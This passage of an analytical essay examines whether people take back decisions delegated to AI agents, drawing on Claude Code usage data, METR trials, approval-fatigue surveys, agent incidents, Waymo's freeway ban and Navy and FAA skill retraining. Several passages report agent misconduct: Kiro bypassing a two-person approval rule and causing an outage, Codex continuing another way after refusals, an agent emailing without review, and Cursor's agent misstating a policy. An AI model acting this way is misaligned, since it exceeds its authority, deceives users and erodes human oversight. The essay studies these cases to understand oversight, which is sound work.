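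An obvious reply is that these citizens have lost nothing they care about. The homeowner who no longer cooks, plans holidays or compares insurance has more free time and fewer worries, and she would refuse to take the decisions back. Raz argues that letting others decide can help people do what they already have reason to do. Telling her that she is worse off despite being content seems condescending, and the same reasoning would let critics dismiss any preference they disliked.

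For any one of these decisions, the reply is convincing if she would still be content after learning how she came to feel that way and what the agent had left out. But her contentment alone can't establish this, because she would be content whether she had discovered that she never liked cooking, got used to life without it, or been steered away from it by an agent.

Tocqueville also made an argument that doesn't depend on how people feel. He thought freedom was more necessary in small matters than in great ones, because people who no longer manage their own affairs will choose their leaders badly. The same may be true of people who leave every small decision to AI agents, though no study described here has tested this over years. If it is, someone may be right to be content with her current agent and still choose the next one badly.

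## What users of AI agents do with their authority

The ratchet argument's conclusion could be wrong even if all its premises are plausible. If delegation grows and seldom reverses, long-time users of AI agents should hand over more decisions than newcomers do and take few back. Programmers are the best group in which to check this, because they were the first to use agents on a large scale and their tools record approvals and interruptions.

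### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users can switch on full automatic approval. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

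Interruptions also became more common with experience. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does in response to one instruction), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

A user who switches on automatic approval lets the agent act without review on choices the user could previously veto. Inertia can't explain this step, because a user who does nothing keeps getting approval requests. Interrupting the agent later usually corrects one piece of work without taking back the agent's authority.

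The figures can't show how often users reversed the step. If 20 of 100 people use automatic approval at first and 40 do so later, 20 may have switched it on and nobody switched it off, or 35 may have switched it on and 15 switched it off. Anthropic also counted sessions, not people, so the same programmer may use automatic approval for a hobby project and check every action at work. The figures for 750 sessions leave out everyone who gave up on Claude Code before then, including anyone who went back to writing code by hand.

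### Less oversight or a different kind

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent. Newcomers who check every action in advance have little need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. They are still supervising, like a homeowner who stops approving each purchase but reads her bank statement every week.

The figures could also mean that people simply check less. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that experienced users grant agents more freedom without intervening much more often. Even when they interrupt 9% of turns, they let about ten in eleven run to the end. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each instruction sets off about 10 actions on average, so interrupting one turn in eleven means intervening about once every 110 actions.

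Users can also step in by refusing permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Claude Code's users approve 93% of these requests, which means they refuse 7%. Suppose a newcomer gets one request per turn, refuses 7% of them, and interrupts another 5% of turns. She steps in on 12% of turns, more often than an experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts 9%. If Anthropic's interruption rate leaves out refusals, it could therefore rise even while users step in less often overall.

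Harder tasks may explain some of the rise in interruptions, since they need more human input. Among Anthropic's own employees, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop seems to have come more from the agent needing less correction than from employees no longer paying attention.

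To find out whether oversight is fading, researchers would have to know which mistakes users missed. If experienced users catch a larger share of the agent's serious mistakes than newcomers do, their oversight has improved, even if they approve few actions in advance. Anthropic counted the times people stepped in, but did not count the times they should have stepped in and didn't.

Anthropic was also studying its own product. It uses these results to argue that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, a rule that would make Claude Code slower to use. Claude classified the sessions, and for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't read the conversations to check its work. Programming may also be a best case for oversight, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works.

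### Why users interrupt

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user corrected the agent or gave it technical information it lacked. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Users also interrupted to take over, either because they had received enough help to continue alone (7%) or because they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or releasing the code (another 7%).

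Even if all of those users were taking decisions back, this would be rare. They account for 14% of interruptions, which is about one turn in 80 at the rate experienced users interrupt. Many of them probably took nothing back. A programmer who always releases her own code never handed that decision over, and one who tests a feature by hand today may let the agent test the next one.

Programmers also delegate execution decisions much more than planning decisions. In its second study, which covered roughly 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change. These averages don't show whether users make a smaller share of planning decisions as they gain experience with the agent.

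People who understood a task well let the agent do more of it. In a typical expert's session, each instruction led to 12 actions by the agent, compared with five in a novice's. Comparative advantage fits this pattern better than lost skill as a reason for delegating, since experts could probably have done more of the work themselves.

Novices were more likely to give up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of other users'. Giving up counts as taking a decision back only if the person then does the task herself, which someone who has never written a program may be unable to do.

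### Developers who would not work without AI

A trial by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into difficulty because many developers didn't want to work without AI. In early 2025, METR had found that AI tools made tasks take 19% longer for experienced open-source developers. It began this second trial that August with 57 developers, including ten from the first. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

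METR had more trouble recruiting and keeping developers for its trial because more of them than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

The trial probably left out the tasks and people that AI helps most. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have slowed either group slightly. METR considers the results unreliable.

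METR's findings are better evidence that the developers were unwilling to work without AI than that they were unable to. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, and they did finish tasks without AI, which allowed METR to compare their work with and without it. If they had lost most of their skill, AI should have saved them far more time on the tasks they submitted. However, they might have held back the tasks they could no longer do without AI. To find out, METR would need to compare how long the same developers take to do similar tasks without AI in different years.

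One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, even though METR paid $50 an hour and the extra 18 hours would have earned $900. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, though people who are used to taking an Uber can usually still walk.

Lower pay may also have led some developers to refuse to work without AI, since the rate fell from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50. METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more.

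The ratchet's third premise requires only that a handover makes the principal want the decision back less. Unwillingness would be enough if the handover caused it, but the tools had also improved, and that may be the cause instead. Someone who had never used AI might also refuse to spend 20 hours on a task that AI could finish in two.

### Approving out of fatigue

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which may be an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves.

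One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring". Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. A third said they had three hours to deliver some work, read none of the code, and shipped it once it passed a test. These people resemble the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, who approves proposals unread when she has too many of them or too little time.

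A record of approvals therefore can't show that someone wants the agent to decide, as Salerno and colleagues point out. The 93% approval rate could come from satisfied users, tired ones or both. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When the agent did more than it should have, a human had usually approved the action.

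Despite this fatigue, people still examine some requests carefully. In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain greater control of the computer, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. One interviewee preferred to delete files personally, even when the agent was right that they should be deleted. They had also become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents, so attention can increase as well as fade.

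Even when users veto an agent's request, they can't always tell whether it complies. This interviewee once refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

### Regret about an email

People may also object to an action after the agent has taken it. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. In one task, the agent emailed a professor without first showing the students a draft.

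On average, the students rated the agent's success at 3.7 out of 5, but their wish to be asked first at 4.65. All 20 mentioned the agent sending without review when asked what was most confusing or risky about the task. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for people's regret that an agent acted without their authorisation, even if it did the job well.

It is debatable whether the agent exceeded its mandate. The task was to draft and send an email, and one student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it but still thought it should have waited for a review. Asking people what was risky also invites complaints. But the students objected to some actions more than others. When the agent compared internship offers and recommended one, they rated their wish to be asked first at only 2.5, because they could ignore the recommendation.

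Regret didn't lead any of them to reject the agent. Nine said they would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven for many everyday ones. Most wanted better previews and stronger requests for confirmation. Like the people in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, they wanted to keep the final say. Nobody followed up to see whether they kept to these limits.

Participants in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) also often planned to supervise the AI. The 56 participants, at a Milan university, watched seven short videos, each with an answer to a question about it that supposedly came from an AI system. After each answer, they said how they would use the AI for a similar task in future. They chose to use it and verify its work in 58.7% of the 392 trials, to reject its help in 29.1%, and to delegate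 fully in 12.2%. Even when they rated their trust as high, they chose to verify or reject 79% of the time.

Saying that one will check an answer takes no effort, and these choices had no effect on what happened next. They also shifted during a session meant to last about 15 minutes: the odds of choosing an option that gave the AI more control rose by about 22% with each video, although trust did not rise. That would more than triple the odds from the first video to the seventh. The estimate is very imprecise, and Chiatti and colleagues can't tell whether fatigue or growing familiarity with the AI or the task caused the increase.

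### Customers and companies that changed course

Some people do withdraw after a failure. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 reported incidents involving AI agents. In one, the AI support agent of Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, falsely told customers that a rule limited them to one device. Customers complained publicly, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

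These users left because of a false statement about the service, not a bad decision about their code. Those who moved to a rival AI tool also didn't take back any of the decisions they had delegated.

The incidents also show that agents can gain authority no one chose to give them, which a count of deliberate handovers would miss. Amazon's programming agent Kiro was supposed to fix a bug, but it inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

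Companies have also brought people back after replacing them with AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. He said it was recruiting people again, though it also kept the AI assistant. Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice system, then reversed the decision in August 2025. The union had disputed the bank's claim that staff were getting fewer calls, and the bank admitted that its assessment had been wrong.

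Technically, both companies switched delegates, since their managers had never answered the phones themselves. They could switch because people who knew the work were still available. The bank reversed its decision about a month after announcing the cuts, before its staff had time to get out of practice. It also had a union with a reason to challenge its figures, which a homeowner doesn't have.

### Waymo on California's freeways

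Public authorities can withdraw permission from a machine even if its users are satisfied with it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, Waymo paused these rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction, and later resumed them, starting in Phoenix.

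On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered another construction closure, this time on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo then stopped its freeway rides nationwide. The ban is temporary, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), so it may be lifted, as the pause in May was.

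The ban followed a series of visible failures, although Waymo's overall crash record was good. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ban could still be reasonable, because an average like this is a poor guide to the danger a car poses to workers in a closed lane.

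California suspended the permits of Cruise, a former rival, in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise lost its deployment permit and its permit to test cars without a human operator, according to a paper from the California State Assembly.

A ban of this kind doesn't return the driving to passengers. Someone who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway can drive herself, call a human driver, or take a Waymo by slower streets. She takes the driving back only if she drives herself, and even then she didn't choose to stop delegating.

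In most of these cases, people took decisions back after a failure that others could see. If that is typical, someone whose agent makes slightly worse choices every year may never be prompted to act. But these cases may not be typical, because newspapers and incident databases pick up reversals that follow a public failure and miss the person who quietly goes back to choosing her own groceries.

### What a better study would count

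Outside programming, none of these studies both followed the same people over time and counted their handovers and take-backs. Chiatti and colleagues propose part of the method, which is to log how much of a task someone hands over, how she checks the result, and whether she recovers control. They haven't yet done this, and their plan covers only single tasks. To test for a ratchet, researchers would need to know who made each kind of decision every time it came up over several years.

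To measure how often people take decisions back from AI agents, researchers would have to recruit people before they began using agents and keep following those who stopped. They would also have to distinguish people who take a decision back from those who add a veto or change agents. For decisions that come up only once a year, the study would have to be large. If 2% of households that had delegated their insurance took it back each year, researchers who followed 1,000 of them for two years would record only about 40 take-backs.

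Researchers would also need to know who had a reason to take a decision back. They could regularly give a random half of the participants an independent comparison of the agent's choices with the alternatives. If this half took back more of the decisions their agents were handling badly than the other half did, lack of information had been stopping them. If they saw the losses and still left those decisions to their agents, the obstacle would have to be something else, such as effort or lost skill.

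Anthropic could provide a partial answer sooner for programming, because it can link a user's Claude Code sessions. It could report how many people switch automatic approval off again, what happened just before they did, and how long they leave it off.

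## Relearning celestial navigation and hand flying

Switching off automatic approval helps a programmer only if she can still check the work or do it herself. People can sometimes regain lost skills, and two institutions have tried to restore them on a large scale. The US Navy resumed teaching its officers to navigate by the stars. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, has urged them since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often.

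### Finding a position from the stars

To find her position, a navigator needs an accurate clock, an almanac and a sextant, which measures how high a star is above the horizon. At any moment, each star is directly above one point on Earth, and she can work out where that point is from the time and the almanac. If the star is 50° above the horizon, it is 40° short of being overhead. Each degree corresponds to 60 nautical miles, so she is somewhere on a circle 2,400 nautical miles from the point below the star.

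A second star gives her a second circle. The two circles cross in two places, usually so far apart that she knows which is right, and she can check the result with a third star. Because Earth turns, a clock error of four seconds can put her position off by a nautical mile.

### How the Navy dropped the skill and brought it back

The Navy cut celestial navigation training in stages as satellite navigation spread. According to TheBlaze's *There was a stir when the Naval Academy stopped teaching this old-school* (2015), which draws on a local newspaper, the US Naval Academy ended its course in 1998 and the fleet stopped all training in 2006. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Academy's own account, dates the Academy's cut to 2006. Both dates for the Academy could be right if it kept a few lessons after ending the full course.

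The U.S. Navy resumed celestial navigation training for ships' navigators in 2011 and for students at the Academy in 2015. Laursen's *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* (2015) presents the lessons as a precaution against cyber-attack and quotes a navigation instructor as saying, "The problem is, there's no backup." Arneson adds that electrical faults or satellite malfunctions are more likely to cause a failure.

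The Academy teaches celestial navigation for three hours, with slides, homework and tests. Officers at the Navy's Surface Warfare School get 26 hours, including practice with a sextant, according to Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine. Nearly 600 Academy students also go on summer training cruises that include celestial navigation, and the sailing team uses it in a race to Bermuda once its boats are 50 miles offshore.

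How good the students become at it is less clear. Arneson calls the three hours "familiarization" and writes that the cruises give students a practical understanding of the benefits of celestial navigation and of a day's work in navigation, but reports no figures for how accurately they can find a position. Michigan Public (2016) reported that when an instructor asked a class of 20 in early 2016 who had ever found a position using the stars, two hesitantly raised their hands. A useful test would be to give graduates a sextant and no satellite signal, and measure how many miles they were off.

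In 2015, the Navy was mostly preparing for a possible threat. Since then, jamming (drowning out satellite signals) and spoofing (broadcasting false ones) have become common near war zones. Spoofing is the harder problem because a spoofed receiver seems to be working while it shows a wrong position, whereas a jammed one usually shows no position. A star sighting accurate to within two miles would reveal a 30-mile error but not a half-mile one. Near a coast, a half-mile error is enough to run a ship aground, so the crew would need radar and landmarks.

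### Air France 447

Pilots' ability to fly by hand became a public concern after Air France flight 447 crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on June 1, 2009. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. French investigators later recommended that pilots regularly practice handling stalls by hand, including at high altitude.

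It is hard to say how much this crash influenced the American advice. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert to airlines, names no accident and cites an analysis of flight data that found manual handling errors had increased. American accidents, including a Colgan Air crash four months before Air France 447, had also raised concerns about training. But the FAA now requires airline pilots to practise flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, the situation the French crew faced.

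### What airline pilots keep and lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. In one condition, the autopilot followed a route programmed into the flight computer. In another, the pilots worked the controls themselves but followed a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. In a third, they had neither the autopilot nor the flight director. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went well off course.

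Only two of the pilots ever practised without either aid, but most still flew well. While approaching the airport area, they missed 7 of 48 speed targets and 5 of 48 altitude targets, compared with 4 and 1 on autopilot. These differences could be due to chance. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 2 of 32 speed targets without the flight director, compared with 12 with it.

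The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight computer, something none of them practised. They had to use radio beacons and charts, and keep track of where they were and what came next. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science. Only one of the 16 completed the test without a significant error. Four failed to begin a descent even though they had read the new altitude from the chart and said it aloud, and three went below the minimum altitude for the approach. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment.

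Casner and colleagues also blocked the airspeed instruments, much as ice did on Air France 447, and switched off the system that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 15 flew on until they triggered the stall warning. Half of the pilots triggered it no more than twice, and the other half between 4 and 13 times. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

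The study can't prove that automation eroded these skills, because the pilots hadn't taken the same tests years earlier. But they all said they had once trained extensively in navigating by beacon, so forgetting is a likely explanation. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors. Perhaps pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills better, or perhaps some people concentrate better both on tests and on ordinary flights.

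Pilots' skill at controlling the aircraft by hand can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that recent practice was a better predictor of how precisely pilots flew than total experience was. Long-haul pilots, who take off and land less often, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, so their test could have missed a loss of precision like this.

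Pilots also need to remember how the automation works. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared 8 current airline pilots with 16 who had not flown for six months to two years. Knowledge of the automated systems seemed to fade more than knowledge of basic flight control. Half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, a loop that aircraft fly while waiting, but time away from flying didn't explain who struggled.

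### From encouragement to required practice

The FAA's 2013 alert encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when they weren't busy. Later that year, the FAA made several exercises compulsory, including recovering from a stall, but gave airlines until 2019 to comply. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encouraged pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and perhaps whole flights. It advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them.

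Its later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends testing pilots in unexpected situations, because many of the standard exercises are too familiar to show their true skill. This guidance isn't binding, but the compulsory exercises remain.

There is little evidence that pilots now fly by hand more often. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016) found that the FAA hadn't checked whether its first alert had worked. Of the nine airlines auditors visited, two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions, and only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm this.

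The FAA later sought approval to survey airlines about their response to the 2017 alert. In its request, *Survey of Industry’s Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007*, it said it had found no other source for this information. In 2022, the FAA wrote that pilots still usually flew by hand only during take-off and landing. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), by the aviation safety group for the Americas, RASG-PA, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight. Neither source indicates a large increase in hand flying, but they measure different things and so can't show a trend.

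Five minutes of hand flying per flight can add up for pilots who fly often. Over a year, a pilot would get almost 17 hours of practice from 200 short flights, compared with two and a half hours from 30 long ones.

Airlines' rules and monitoring discourage pilots from flying by hand more often. In a 2019 survey by the airline industry's trade association, only 36% of respondents said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of more than 20 airlines by Sunjoo Advani, a specialist in pilot training. Respondents commented that pilots feared small deviations would show up in the airline's flight data. Less experienced pilots also tended to practise less.

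It is equally uncertain whether skills have improved. In a 2010 study of 30 American airline pilots, average scores for flying on basic instruments ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, depending on the manoeuvre, below the FAA's standard of 4. Repeating that study with pilots who have done the compulsory exercises would help show whether training has raised their scores. Advani reported in 2025 that 25% to 30% of pilots at one airline outside Europe used the rudder too much after disconnecting the autopilot. Without earlier figures from that airline, this can't show whether its pilots have got better or worse.

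Pilots may relearn quickly. RASG-PA quotes a 2011 master's thesis by Puentes that reported pilots regained up to 75% of their proficiency after five minutes of practice. The crew of Air France 447, however, had less than five minutes. In Lambiotte's model of AI adoption, faster relearning makes it easier for a population to go back to working without AI.

### Keeping the ability without taking back the work

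The Navy still relies on satellites, and airliners still fly mostly on autopilot. Both institutions left the routine work delegated and tried to recover only the ability to take over, which takes much less effort. If the homeowner did the same, she could let an agent choose her insurance almost every year and still be able to choose it herself if she had to. The ratchet argument's third premise would then be weaker, even though she had delegated as much as before.

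Being able to take over helps only if a person knows when to do so. When Air France 447's autopilot disconnected, the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves. But an agent that gradually starts favouring insurers that pay it commission keeps giving answers that look normal, as a spoofed satellite receiver does.

### What a private person could copy

The Navy and the airlines each had a specific failure to prepare for, an authority that could order practice, somewhere safe to practise, instructors who still knew the skill, and ways to test what people had learned. The homeowner can easily name a failure, such as an agent that begins to favour commission, but she has more trouble making herself prepare for it. The wives in Hsu's study apparently began to learn about money as widowhood approached, but the homeowner has no such deadline.

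Nobody orders her to practise, either. Even professionals avoid it when they can. One examiner told the Inspector General's auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during tests, to reduce the risk of a mistake. A government can justify compulsory training for pilots because passengers' lives depend on it, but it would struggle to justify making people compare insurance policies. She could instead set her agent to withhold its recommendation every third year until she had chosen a policy. She could cancel this arrangement, but that would take a deliberate step, so inertia would favour practice.

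Practicing once every three years may not be enough. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained until they were proficient and then stopped flying for four months. They could still control the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculations had deteriorated significantly. Comparing policies depends more on memory and calculation than on hand control, though the homeowner can stop and look things up, which a pilot in trouble often can't. Practice may also preserve only part of a skill. In Park and colleagues' model, people who did a fifth of their tasks without AI still lost most of their capability.

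A simulator for choosing insurance would be easy to build. An agent could show a user last year's quotes, let her choose, and explain what she missed. She could practise several times in an evening without risking any money. But an agent that overlooks good insurers in its real searches might also leave them out of the simulator, so the quotes should come from another source.

The homeowner may have more trouble finding a teacher than the Navy did. Instructor Timothy Tisch gave the Academy his own materials, according to ExecutiveGov. Students could also learn from a standard textbook, because the stars' positions change very little from year to year. Insurance changes much faster, so the homeowner would need a broker, a consumer organisation or an independent AI system that knows the current market. Teachers can also lose skills they don't use. Advani described a senior examiner who had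 trouble flying straight and level by hand in a mode with less computer assistance.

The homeowner would also need a test, because confidence is a poor guide to skill. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the pilots in the 2010 study believed they were still highly skilled, but their average scores fell below the standard on every manoeuvre. Airports test the staff who watch X-ray screens by adding images of weapons to pictures of ordinary bags. An independent service could occasionally add a policy with an obvious gap to the agent's proposals. If the homeowner approved it, the service would tell her before she paid. This would take almost none of her time and test whether she still reads what she approves. The agent shouldn't run the test itself, because a dishonest agent could claim that any bad policy she caught had been part of the test.
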